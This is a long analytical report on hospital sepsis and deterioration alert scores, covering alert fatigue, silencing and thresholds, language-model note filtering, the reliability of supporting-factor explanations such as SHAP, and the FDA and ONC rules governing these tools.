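Staff may have stopped responding over time, but a single percentage can't show a decline, because they may have ignored the alerts from the first day. The two Yale figures also aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of alerts and the other is a share of patients. If a patient triggers ten alerts and a nurse acknowledges one, staff have acknowledged 10% of the alerts but attended to 100% of the patients. Yale also tracked whether nurses completed the eCART steps, which probably raised the second figure. The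 account comes from AgileMD, which sells eCART.

Clinicians responded to TREWS far more often. They entered an evaluation for 89% of its alerts, 53% of them within an hour and 73% within three hours. They judged 38% of the evaluated alerts to be sepsis. This fits the idea that accuracy encourages response, because TREWS sent fewer alerts and clinicians confirmed a larger share of them than would be expected from the PPVs of most sepsis models. But the hospitals, the training and the response page also differed, and the overall response rate doesn't show whether clinicians responded less as alerts accumulated.

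Acknowledgement is an imperfect measure of whether clinicians respond to alerts. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* describes a small randomized trial in which clinicians acknowledged all 48 alerts. The median time to acknowledgement was 169 minutes for messages in the EHR and 102 minutes for pages, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a trial this small. Some clinicians acknowledged the alert only after completing the recommended treatment, so the 100% acknowledgement rate includes alerts that changed nothing.

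Research on wearable monitors offers some indirect evidence that clinicians stop responding to alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. Several studies linked frequent, nonspecific alerts to reduced responsiveness, and in some cases staff had deliberately disabled the alarms. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts across the whole hospital in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them.

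Fatigue from sepsis alerts is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown. A convincing study would follow the same clinicians over time and test whether each additional false alert made them less likely to act on the next true one. None of the sepsis studies described here did this.

### What silencing does

The simplest way to reduce the number of alerts is to silence repeats for a set period after the first. If a patient's score is calculated every 15 minutes and stays above the threshold for eight hours, it could produce 32 alerts. Silencing repeats for eight hours would leave one. The findings on repeated reminders in primary care suggest that removing repeats could help staff respond.

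When Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours at the four health systems, the number of alerts fell substantially, but the PPV stayed low and the NNE stayed high. We would expect this because silencing removes repeats for patients with and without sepsis, which needn't change the proportion of alerts that are true.

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour silence at Tufts, the AUROC for individual scores fell from 0.62 to 0.53, only slightly better than guessing. They think early false alerts probably suppressed later true ones. The timing at Tufts makes this plausible. In the first two hours, 13.6% of scores reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% afterwards, and most sepsis began within 12 hours of arrival. A silence that starts soon after arrival therefore covers much of the period in which patients become septic.

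Suppose a patient triggers an alert at 9 a.m., and the nurse examines her and finds nothing wrong. Her score drops, then crosses the threshold again at 2 p.m., and sepsis begins at 6 p.m. An alert at the second crossing would have given four hours' warning, but the software sends no further alerts until 5 p.m. If her score is still high then, staff get one hour's warning.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Neither found that silencing made alerts more accurate. Wong and colleagues reported the number of alerts and the share that were true, but not the AUROC with silencing, so their results don't rule out a drop in AUROC like the one at Tufts.

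The drop to 0.53 may also overstate the harm to patients. If the nurse had found early signs of infection at 9 a.m. and started treatment, she would have learned nothing new from the silenced alerts. A calculation that treats the silenced hours as low scores would still count them as misses. The Tufts figures also come from a model without local fine-tuning at one health system. A hospital needs to know how often sepsis follows a silenced score in patients whom staff had already examined and dismissed. The hospital could also let a steep new rise in the score end the silence early, although neither study tested this.

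Silencing can also fail because of a mistake on a form. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit in Michigan where the alert stopped only if the nurse completed a screening form correctly. Routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of the alerts there, and preventing those would reduce the number of alerts without turning them off for any patient.

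### Higher thresholds and human screening

Raising the alert threshold reduces false flags but misses more patients with sepsis, as Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* with data from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. Flagging the top 40% of patients by score caught 78% of those who developed sepsis within eight hours and flagged 39% of the others. Flagging only the top 20% caught 66% and flagged 19% of the others. The higher threshold roughly halved the false flags but missed 12 more of every 100 septic patients. At Mass General Brigham, no threshold raised the PPV of ESM v2 above 50%.

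Another option is to hold back each alert until the record contains a sign of organ dysfunction, as clinicians asked the TREWS developers to do. This should make alerts more credible, but it shortens the lead time that justifies a prediction model.

A hospital can also have staff screen the alerts before a doctor sees the patient. Wong and colleagues recommend bedside nurse screens or team huddles but did not test them. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* describes a hospital program with an average of 9.4 alerts a day. Doctors evaluated one patient for every five alerts and diagnosed sepsis in one of every 4.1 patients they evaluated. That is about 20 alerts per diagnosis, of which about four led to a medical evaluation. This saved doctors a good deal of work, but someone had to review the other alerts, and the number of septic patients among them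 can't be calculated from these ratios.

### Models that abstain or read the notes

COMPOSER, the sepsis model from San Diego, is designed to label a case "indeterminate" instead of giving a prediction when the patient's data look unfamiliar, for instance because of a recording error or many missing values (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). This avoids alerts based on data the model wasn't trained to handle. But an indeterminate result doesn't show whether the patient is safe, so staff still need another way to screen those patients.

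*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, a successor to COMPOSER that uses a large language model to read clinical notes only when COMPOSER's score is near the threshold. A score of 0.75 or higher always triggers an alert. For a score between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model extracts signs and symptoms from the notes, and a separate calculation ranks sepsis against conditions that resemble it. In this range, the system sends an alert only if sepsis is among the five most likely diagnoses and the language model finds a suspicion of bacterial infection.

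In tests on past visits, the PPV rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity stayed at about 72%. False alarms fell from 0.037 to 0.0087 per patient-hour. In a 20-bed unit, that would mean about four false alarms a day instead of about 18. Results were similar in live use at two emergency departments over six weeks in 2024. The language model couldn't replace COMPOSER, because its sensitivity was only 34% when it judged sepsis from the notes alone.

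The PPV of 52.9% is much higher than it would be among all emergency patients, because 16.6% of the selected visits involved sepsis. If the PPV describes visits, specificity was about 87%. At that specificity and the same sensitivity, the PPV would be about 15% in a department where 3% of visits involved sepsis. That estimate is probably too low, since a typical department has more patients with minor problems who are easy to rule out. The drop of about three quarters in false alarms is more informative than the PPV, because both versions were tested on the same patients.

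Two of the researchers reviewed the charts of 50 patients with false alarms and agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. They conclude that most such patients would benefit from the alert. However, if the treating doctor had already written down that suspicion, the alert would have added little. The filter lets a borderline alert through only if the notes record a suspicion of infection, so it may hold back alerts for patients whose infection nobody has considered. The study didn't measure whether clinicians responded more often to the filtered alerts.

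### When staff can check only a few patients

A hospital with limited staff may find more cases with the model that has the lower AUROC, because AUROC gives equal weight to the whole ranking and the staff can check only the patients at the top. Suppose two of ten patients are becoming septic. Model A ranks them third and fourth, and model B ranks them first and seventh. Of the 16 pairs of a septic and a non-septic patient, model A orders 12 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75, and model B orders 11 correctly, for 0.69. A nurse who has time to check four patients finds both cases with A and one with B. If she can check only two, she finds neither with A and one with B.

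Chan and colleagues found this reversal in a simulation of a proposed alert system at NewYork-Presbyterian, in which one physician assistant would cover 200 patients per shift. Epic's score had an AUROC of 0.826, and a model they had trained on the hospitals' own data had an AUROC of 0.806. When the assistant could check 10 to 30 patients per shift, their model found an average of 13% more cases than Epic's, and up to 23% more.

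Capacity also affects the best threshold. In the simulation, a flagged patient has a 60% chance of joining the list for a check, and an unflagged patient has a 10% chance because other clinicians sometimes request checks. If the list is longer than the assistant can handle, the assistant checks a random selection of the patients on it. Suppose 10 of the 200 patients are becoming septic. A low threshold flags 40 patients, including 7 of the 10 who are becoming septic, and a high threshold flags 20, including 6 of the 10.

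| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on the list | 40 | 30 |
| Septic patients on the list | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Septic patients checked, with time for 20 checks | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Septic patients checked, with time for 40 checks | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The low threshold does worse when clinicians have time for only 20 checks, because some checks go to falsely flagged patients instead of septic ones. The high threshold does worse when they have time for 40, because it flags too few patients and leaves ten checks unused. In the full simulation, fixed thresholds that ignored capacity found up to 40% fewer cases than the best threshold.

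A real physician assistant would probably check the patients with the highest scores first. Chan and colleagues tested this too, and fixed thresholds still did much worse when capacity was low. The 60% and 10% figures are less certain because they come from consulting a clinician at the hospital, not from recorded behavior. The simulation counts how many septic patients are checked in time, but it doesn't show how many would benefit.

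It also fixes the response to a flag at 60%, however many flags are false, so it leaves out alert fatigue. In the example with time for 40 checks, the low threshold finds more cases, but the high threshold would find more if the extra false alerts reduced the response to below about 53%.

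## What does a list of supporting factors let a clinician check?

Most alerts are false, so a nurse who gets one has to work out quickly whether the patient is really deteriorating. To help, many displays list supporting factors beside the score, such as a fast pulse or a high lactate. She can use the list to check whether a value behind the score is wrong or has a harmless cause, but not whether the score itself is accurate.

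### What the displays contain

A factor list can give only the names of the inputs, or it can add their current values, the times staff recorded them, their shares of the score and their trends. A nurse who reads only "lactate" has to open the laboratory results to find the value and its time, while one who reads "lactate 4.1, nine hours ago" can see that the result is old.

Two Epic documents describe its displays in outline, but neither explains how Epic calculates a factor's contribution. *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), written when ESM v1 was the current sepsis model, says that clinicians can hover over the score to see which parameters it takes into account. Epic makes details of how it developed the model available to its customers. *Predictive DSI* (2025), a statement on how Epic manages the risks of its prediction tools, promises documentation and visual aids that help users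 understand "the factors considered".

Houston Methodist's *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021) tells doctors that they can add the EDI score to their patient list, and that an overview report in the chart shows the score with its contributing factors. In UNC Health's *Deterioration Index Score Champion Feature* (2022), a nurse describes using the score to track whether a patient's health is improving or declining and to see why it might be getting worse. UNC Health's display also shows how long ago someone last reviewed the score, according to *Deterioration Index Score Champion* (2022). A doctor interviewed for that article treats a jump in the score like a change in vital signs, as a reason to go to the bedside and talk to the nurse.

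Hospitals report different numbers of inputs for the EDI. Houston Methodist counts 16 and Asante, another health system, counts 17. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a study from Stanford, gives 31. The three sites may have had different versions or counted differently, for example by treating the parts of a coma scale as one input or several. Unlike NEWS, the EDI has no public formula that a nurse could use to check the score.

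Clinicians wanted the record to contain a sign of organ dysfunction before each TREWS alert. That sign would give them at least one concrete finding to look up, whatever else the display listed.

CONCERN needs a different kind of checking because its inputs describe what nurses did. NENIC's *CONCERN* (2023), a slide presentation by the system's developers, shows that the model uses the timing and frequency of nurses' entries and phrases in their notes, such as "MD aware". The developers call the approach interpretable, and each input is easy to understand, but its effect on the score may not be. In one of their analyses, patients whose breathing rate was recorded more often had a higher risk of death, while patients whose heart rate was recorded more often had a lower risk. A doctor who saw "frequent heart rate entries" on a list would probably guess wrong about whether they were linked to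 higher or lower risk.

It is also unclear how much detail clinicians want. Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025), in *Be Really Careful about That*, interviewed seven physicians and eight nurses about prototype displays for eCART. One physician thought it was enough to label each factor's contribution as moderate or high. Another saw no point in a complete list, because they could do nothing about the chloride at the bottom of it. A nurse wanted the current values, because staff can treat a critically low potassium.

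The warning in the study's title came from a physician worried about color. Clinicians already read colored or bold values as abnormal. If a display also uses color or bold for values that raised the score, clinicians have to remember which meaning applies, and the physician doubted that anyone would remember in a stressful moment.

### How software calculates a factor's contribution

Ranking the inputs of a logistic regression such as ESM v1 takes only a short calculation. A ranking by weight times value makes sense only when the patient is compared with a reference patient. The table uses invented weights.

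| Input | Weight | This patient | Weight × value | Typical patient | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 0.02 | 110 | 2.2 | 80 | 0.6 |
| Age (years) | 0.03 | 70 | 2.1 | 60 | 0.3 |

Ranked by the plain products, pulse comes first and lactate last, although the lactate is four times the typical value. Even a normal pulse of 80 would have contributed 1.6. If we instead compare the patient with a typical one, lactate accounts for 1.5 of the total difference of 2.4, or 63%. That total difference multiplies the odds by e^2.4, or about 11, so if the typical patient's risk is 2%, this patient's is about 18%. A different reference patient would change the list again. If the reference patient were also 70, for example, age would contribute nothing.

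A gradient-boosted tree model such as ESM v2 has no single weight for lactate, because the effect of lactate can depend on the blood pressure. The usual solution is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. The method known as SHAP applies it to predictions. As Jalali, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Hospitals*, write it, each prediction ŷ becomes a constant plus one contribution φ per input:

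ŷ = constant + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ

Suppose a model estimates risk from lactate and blood pressure. The risk is 2% when both are normal, 10% with high lactate alone, 8% with low blood pressure alone, and 30% with both. A patient with both has a risk 28 percentage points above the 2% baseline. To divide those 28 points between the two inputs, the software adds them one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the risk.

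| Order | Added by lactate | Added by blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then blood pressure | 8 (from 2% to 10%) | 20 (from 10% to 30%) |
| Blood pressure, then lactate | 22 (from 8% to 30%) | 6 (from 2% to 8%) |
| Average | 15 | 13 |

Lactate gets 15 points and blood pressure gets 13, which add up to 28. The 66 inputs of ESM v2 have more than 10⁹² possible orders, so software for tree models uses a shortcut that gives the same kind of answer without trying them all. Epic's two documents do not say whether its displays use Shapley values.

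The 15 points listed for lactate understate how much the risk would fall if the lactate were normal. It would fall by 22 points, from 30% to 8%. Alone, lactate adds 8 points and the other input adds 6. Another 14 points appear only when both are present, and the method splits them equally between the two. A list with one number per factor cannot show how much of the risk depends on the combination.

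Related inputs can also make the list misleading. To calculate the risk "without" lactate, the software has to replace the patient's value, usually with values from other patients, and this can create combinations that never occur in real people. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that Shapley values can be misleading when inputs are highly correlated. Splitting the credit between related inputs can also hide a problem. If a model used both systolic and mean blood pressure, each might get 6.5 of the 13 points, and an unrelated factor worth 8 points would then rank above both.

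### What a clinician can check

A wrong value is the easiest problem to spot in a list of supporting factors. If someone types a breathing rate of 61 instead of 16, the score may jump, and a list that shows "breathing rate 61" will make the reason obvious. Hospital data do contain such errors. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, had to remove mean arterial pressures below 20 and convert a temperature that someone had apparently recorded in Fahrenheit.

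Old values are harder to notice, because a lactate of 4.1 looks the same whether the sample was taken ten minutes ago or before the patient received two liters of fluid. The clinicians in the eCART interviews asked how old the data were. For the later interviews, Butler and colleagues added "comet" graphs, which used color and shape to show the age of the values and how much they varied.

A clinician may also know a harmless reason for an abnormal value. A patient with chronic kidney disease, for example, may have had the same high creatinine for years. A nurse who sees creatinine at the top of the list can compare it with last month's result. One nurse told Butler and colleagues that existing conditions inflate the scores, so staff have to check the patient's background before they send a rapid response team.

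However, the list doesn't show how much to discount the score. Suppose the patient in the Shapley example has a high lactate because of a seizure half an hour ago. A doctor who subtracts lactate's 15 points from 30% gets 15%, but the model gives a risk of 8% for low blood pressure with a normal lactate. The software would have to run the model again with a normal lactate value to get that figure.

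Finally, a clinician may be able to tell from the list whether the score reflects her own decisions. A doctor who saw antibiotics among the factors for ESM v1 would know that the score was partly based on her own suspicion of sepsis. EHRIntelligence reports that in one study of that model, clinicians had first acted a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the higher thresholds.

A clinician's worry is harder to recognize in the list when the factor is a test result. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues note in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019) that the decision to order a test may reflect that worry. Jalali and colleagues trained models on about 200,000 admissions to three hospitals and were surprised that some rarely ordered tests, including a tumor marker and a thyroid antibody, were among the most important inputs. One possible reason is that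 doctors order these tests only for particular kinds of patients. If so, the order itself carries information, but the list would show only the result.

### What the list leaves out

A clinician may not be able to tell from a list of factors whether the model weighted them correctly. Hardt and colleagues describe a ventilated patient whose tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, was 500 milliliters. That volume is normal, yet it was associated with a high risk. Staff record tidal volume only for ventilated patients, and they more often set a fixed volume, commonly 500 milliliters, for the most serious cases. A doctor who saw "tidal volume 500" on a list would find it odd and couldn't tell whether its weight reflected a real pattern in past patients or was wrong. Either way, changing the volume wouldn't make the patient safer.

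A list of supporting factors can include only information the model receives. A physician told Butler and colleagues about a patient who was sent home with an oxygen saturation of 100%. The doctor responsible didn't know that the patient was on supplemental oxygen, because the display didn't show it. The EDI uses supplemental oxygen as an input, so a list of its factors could include it, but not a daughter's remark that her father isn't making sense today.

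A list of supporting factors doesn't let a clinician check whether the score is calibrated at their hospital. Suppose patients with these readings develop sepsis half as often at a second hospital. The risk for the patient with high lactate and low blood pressure would be 15% there, but the model would still give 30%. The list would be the same at both hospitals, attributing 54% of the increase to lactate and 46% to blood pressure. Only comparing past scores with patients' outcomes would reveal the miscalibration, which is why Wong and colleagues recommend local validation of ESM v2.

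A list of the largest contributors to risk doesn't show a clinician why a patient's score is low. The results may be reassuring, the laboratory may not have reported them yet, or a drug such as a beta-blocker may be keeping the pulse down. Staff also have little reason to open the list if no alert has fired.

### How good are the explanations themselves?

An explanation can fail because it doesn't match the model's calculation (a lack of fidelity) or because it makes no clinical sense (a lack of plausibility). "Tidal volume 500" may be faithful but implausible, while a sensible explanation about kidney failure may have nothing to do with how the model calculated the score.

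In 2019, Hardt and colleagues used intensive-care records to test whether explanations of risk predictions were plausible. They looked for patients whose predicted risk of death had risen by at least half since the doctors' morning assessment and had reached 20% or more. Each patient also had at least 40 new entries in the record, too many to read quickly. With each of several methods, the researchers selected three recent results to explain the rise. An intensive-care doctor and two medical students then reviewed 40 alerts about such patients and judged whether the selected results were evidence that the patient had become worse.

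The raters accepted 57% of the results chosen by the best method, compared with 24% of results picked at random. Two simpler statistical methods reached 52%, but with only 40 alerts, the difference between 52% and 57% could easily be due to chance. Even with the best method, the raters did not consider over 40% of the chosen results to be evidence of decline. The alerts also came from a different model than the explanations did, so the test measured the explanations' plausibility, not their fidelity.

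One case shows why a good explanation needs the patient's earlier values. The predicted risk for a patient with presumed sepsis rose from 62% to 86%. A method that looked for abnormal values picked a fever, low urine output and an oxygen saturation of 100%. It probably picked the oxygen reading because patients on ventilators often have such readings. The best method instead picked the low urine output and a fall in blood pressure, from a mean of 95 to 74. Neither pressure is alarming in isolation, but the fall needed urgent evaluation, and an ordinary flag for abnormal results might have missed it.

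Brankovic and colleagues used ward data from an Australian hospital whose system recorded which measurement had triggered each "red flag" for deterioration. They trained models to predict a red flag within eight hours, then checked whether the top factor in each explanation was the measurement that later triggered it. With SHAP, the two matched in 48% of cases for a gradient-boosted tree model and 69% for a neural network. A second explanation method applied to the neural network reached 73%.

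The tree model did worst mainly because an administrative factor, such as length of stay, came first in 37% of its explanations, and length of stay can't trigger a red flag. Without those cases, the top factor matched 75% to 80% of the time for every method. A hospital could make its lists more useful by hiding administrative factors, but the lists would reflect the model less accurately.

Brankovic and colleagues also report that the methods agreed on the top factor in 84% of cases, but on the top two in only 20% and the top three in less than 3%. A display with three factors could therefore look different for almost every patient, depending on which method the vendor chose. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because low oxygen and fast breathing, for example, may point to the same lung problem. The 84% figure is puzzling, because an administrative factor came first in 37% of the tree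 model's explanations but in only 3% of those from one of the neural network methods. For the same predictions, those two could have agreed on the top factor at most about two thirds of the time.

A more serious limitation for hospital use is that the study included only correct predictions, so it doesn't show what the explanations look like for false alerts. The recorded trigger is also only the first measurement to cross a threshold, not the illness that caused it.

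More recent work uses language models to write readable explanations of the data. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to predict death in hospital after admission to intensive care, then gave a small language model each patient's data and predicted risk and prompted it to explain the prediction. The language model did so either in one step or in four: interpreting the data, applying guidelines, considering possible diagnoses and writing the summary.

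They measured fidelity by the overlap between the factors in each explanation and the three largest SHAP contributions, dividing the number of shared factors by the number of distinct factors across both lists. Two lists of three that share one factor have an overlap of 0.2. The overlap averaged 0.17 for the single-step explanations and 0.08 for the four-step ones, so a typical explanation shared at most one factor with the SHAP list. Both versions scored around 0.7 out of 1 for plausibility. The four-step version referred to clinical guidelines far more often, which would probably make it more convincing to a doctor, even though it matched the model's calculation less closely.

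This mismatch is not surprising, because the language model did not receive the SHAP values. It explained why a patient like this might die, not why the prediction model produced this number. The evidence is also thin, because the comparison covered 14 patients, used a language model with only three billion parameters, and relied on automated scoring instead of clinicians' ratings. A stronger model that received the SHAP values would probably match them much better.

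An explanation would still need to disclose missing data. In the test data, lactate was missing for 82% of stays and temperature for 93%. Zhu and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation may sound more certain than such incomplete data justify.

### Can an explanation justify a decision?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that a list of supporting factors can't let a clinician check a prediction, at least with current methods. They point out that an explanation can be wrong even when the prediction is right, and that a clinician can't tell when this has happened.

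Their other objection applies even when the explanation is accurate. A heat map on a chest X-ray may show which area influenced the model but not which feature of that area mattered. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model used the same sign she would have. A factor list is similarly incomplete. If it includes "lactate", the model may have responded to the level, to a recent rise, or to the fact that someone ordered the test.

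"The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care" concludes that trust in a model should come from careful testing on patients, in the hospital where it was developed and elsewhere, and that regulators shouldn't require explanations. It does support using explanation methods to find faults in a model as a whole. Its argument against requiring explanations is relevant to US regulation, which takes into account whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

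The objection is convincing if the list is meant to show that a score is right. Brankovic and colleagues' finding that the methods disagree supports it, because three lists that name different factors can't all fully explain why the patient is at risk. One could reply that the list is only meant to help staff catch errors in the data. A nurse who sees "breathing rate 61" can check it without knowing how the model combined it with everything else. If the list names the wrong factor, she loses only the few seconds it takes to look it up.

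Brankovic and colleagues defend imperfect explanations somewhat more broadly. They would not use an explanation to choose a treatment unless several methods agreed and changes to the inputs had the expected effects, both in the model and in real patients. But they think a doctor who knows little about a patient could benefit from a suggestion that is correct only half the time. That benefit depends on the doctor treating it as a suggestion. A wrong factor could be worse than no list if it leads her to look for a lung problem while the patient is bleeding. Tests of the explanations can't show whether clinicians are misled in this way, because that depends on how clinicians behave.

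Checking the list for data errors can help clinicians dismiss false alerts, but it does little to help them find patients the score missed. When an error raises the score enough to trigger an alert, the wrong value may appear on the list. An error that lowers the score, such as a blood pressure of 80 entered as 130, may prevent the alert, so nobody looks at the list.

It is also unclear how often these lists help. Hardt and colleagues left open whether explanations help clinicians identify false alerts, and none of the studies described here counted the data errors that staff caught with a list. A hospital could test this by asking nurses to review past alerts, some of them caused by a wrong or outdated value, with and without the supporting factors. The comparison group should still see the current values and their times, because that information alone might let nurses catch most of the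 same errors.

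## What do US rules say a clinician must be able to review?

Neither of the two main federal rules on these scores requires a display that lets a clinician check an individual prediction. Under one, software can avoid regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical device if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA holds that sepsis alerts can't meet this condition because staff have too little time for that review. The other rule has required vendors of electronic health records since January 2025 to disclose how they built and tested their prediction tools, but that requirement ends on December 28, 2026.

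### The four conditions for exemption

Software intended to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device under US law. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets all four of the following conditions, paraphrased here from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
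2. It is intended to display, analyze or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as treatment guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when making a decision about an individual patient.

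Software that fails any one of these criteria remains a device, so the FDA can require the developer to obtain authorization before selling it.

A score isn't exempt just because it is part of an EHR. A separate provision of the Act can exempt software that stores patient records, but the FDA judges each function of a product individually, so an exemption for storing a blood pressure reading doesn't extend to a score calculated from that reading.

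Whether a score is exempt also depends on the data it uses. The FDA allows an exempt tool to analyze medical information, such as a single laboratory result or blood pressure, but not a pattern, such as repeated measurements from a monitor. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two. Routine vital signs from separate checks generally don't count as a pattern, so a score that uses a nurse's occasional readings has a stronger case for exemption than one that uses a continuous feed from a bedside monitor.

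### How the FDA reads "independently review"

The Act's wording on independent review doesn't mention time, but the FDA has considered it when interpreting the Act. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA used the condition about recommendations to exclude software for time-critical decisions. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency removed that limit in its guidance of January 6, 2026, but kept time pressure as a consideration under independent review. The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions on two pages.

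Sepsis alerts are still devices after the move, though the legal reasoning has changed. The FDA now writes that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the review condition because a professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the recommendation. Its examples of devices include software that analyzes a patient's information to "detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. The FDA says this software is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive, including "an alarm which supports time-critical decision-making".

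The FDA reaches the same conclusion about software that analyzes hourly oxygen and heart rate measurements to "identify signs of patient deterioration and alert an HCP" (a health care professional). The sepsis example fails only the conditions on recommendations and independent review, but this one fails all four because the FDA also considers hourly measurements a pattern.

The FDA's concern is automation bias, which it defines as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". A user may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt came. The FDA reasons that urgency makes this worse because the user has less time to consider other information. Independent review could help with wrong advice but not with a missing prompt, because if the score never flags a patient, the clinician has no recommendation to review.

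Turning off a score's alarm probably wouldn't exempt it from device requirements. The FDA gives the example of a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for that tool, but it does intend to enforce them for an otherwise identical tool that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Neither tool has an alarm. A deterioration score shown only as a colored mark on a patient list resembles the second tool because it still predicts events over hours.

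Read literally, the guidance would exclude software that summons an urgent review, whether it uses a machine-learning model or a simple score such as NEWS2, because the decision is equally time-critical in both cases. This is odd for NEWS2, which a nurse can calculate by hand.

The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. One paper from another field can't establish how often clinicians over-rely on a sepsis score. Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA also hasn't defined "time-critical". This matters little for sepsis, which the agency names as time-critical, but more for a score that a hospital uses once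 a day to decide which patients a specialist nurse should visit.

### Could a supporting-factor display meet the condition?

The FDA recommends that developers give clinicians four kinds of information, and a list of supporting factors covers only part of this information.

| What the FDA recommends | What a factor list supplies |
|---|---|
| The intended use, users and patients | Nothing |
| The required inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need | The names of the inputs that contributed most |
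| A plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies | Nothing |
| Relevant information about this patient, including missing or unexpected values | Some of the patient's values, but often not the missing ones |

The FDA applies these recommendations to a non-urgent decision in its example of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer had trained the tool on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and the clinicians had enough time and training to assess the studies behind it. The FDA still classes the tool as a device because the developer didn't adequately disclose the inputs, gave too little detail about the development and validation data, and provided nothing to help clinicians understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

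A factor list would address the last of these faults and perhaps part of the first. It would not supply the missing details of the data, which a clinician needs to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. A developer could put those details on a linked page, since the FDA accepts information in the labeling as well as on the screen. A factor list with good documentation might therefore satisfy the condition for a tool that is not used under time pressure.

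If a hospital has refitted ESM v2 on local data, its clinicians would need the results of the hospital's own validation, which the vendor can't supply in a standard document.

Under the FDA's view of time pressure, a sepsis alert can't qualify for the exemption, however good its display is. A developer could dispute that view, because the guidance isn't binding and the Act requires only that the software be intended to enable independent review. Michigan's median lead time of about seven hours gives this argument some support because it leaves plenty of time to read a chart. But Emory's was much shorter, and a nurse who receives an alert can't tell how much lead time that patient has.

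The dispute also depends on what "the basis" of a recommendation means. If it means the patient's data, a nurse can review a pulse or a lactate result within minutes. But no list of factors allows a full review if the basis includes how the model weighted those data. The FDA takes a position between these two, recommending that developers explain the general method and how it applied to the patient, but not that they let the clinician repeat the calculation.

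### Authorized products and the scores inside EHRs

A developer whose software fails a condition can seek FDA authorization for it as a device. Authorized sepsis products include Sepsis ImmunoScore, from Prenosis, and TREWS, whose authorization became public in May 2026. Each authorization covers a specific product and stated use, so neither is evidence that ESM v2 or the EDI is accurate. Authorization also doesn't by itself mean the FDA found that a product saves lives. The claim that TREWS reduces deaths comes from research by its developers at Johns Hopkins, which the company uses, and is not an FDA conclusion.

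The status of the scores that EHR vendors supply is less clear, because the FDA's guidance describes types of software and doesn't rule on individual products. ESM v2 closely matches the sepsis example, because it analyzes a patient's record and can alert staff. The EDI matches the deterioration example less closely, since it also uses age and laboratory results, but hospitals use it for equally urgent decisions.

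In the cardiovascular example, the FDA keeps the 24-hour version under its oversight even though it has no alarm. This weakens an argument a vendor might make, that it supplies only a number and the hospital creates the alert by choosing a threshold.

The FDA's reading of the Act gives no reason to consider a sepsis alert exempt from device review, even if the alert has not been through it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog commentary, claims that many decision-support tools inside EHRs fall outside that review, which may be true of such tools in general. A hospital should ask the vendor whether the FDA has authorized the exact version it is buying, and for what use.

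### What HTI-1 made vendors disclose

The disclosure rule comes from another agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification program for EHR software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments. ONC published the rule, known as HTI-1, in January 2024, adding requirements for prediction tools to the certification standard.

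HTI-1 required vendors to provide "source attributes" by the end of 2024. These are facts about each tool, and the set is often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic, a prediction tool has 31 of these attributes, including who developed and funded it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data behind it, how well it performs, and how the developer validated it and will maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that vendors must describe the attributes in plain language, on the screen or through a link. Vendors also had to manage the risks of their tools.

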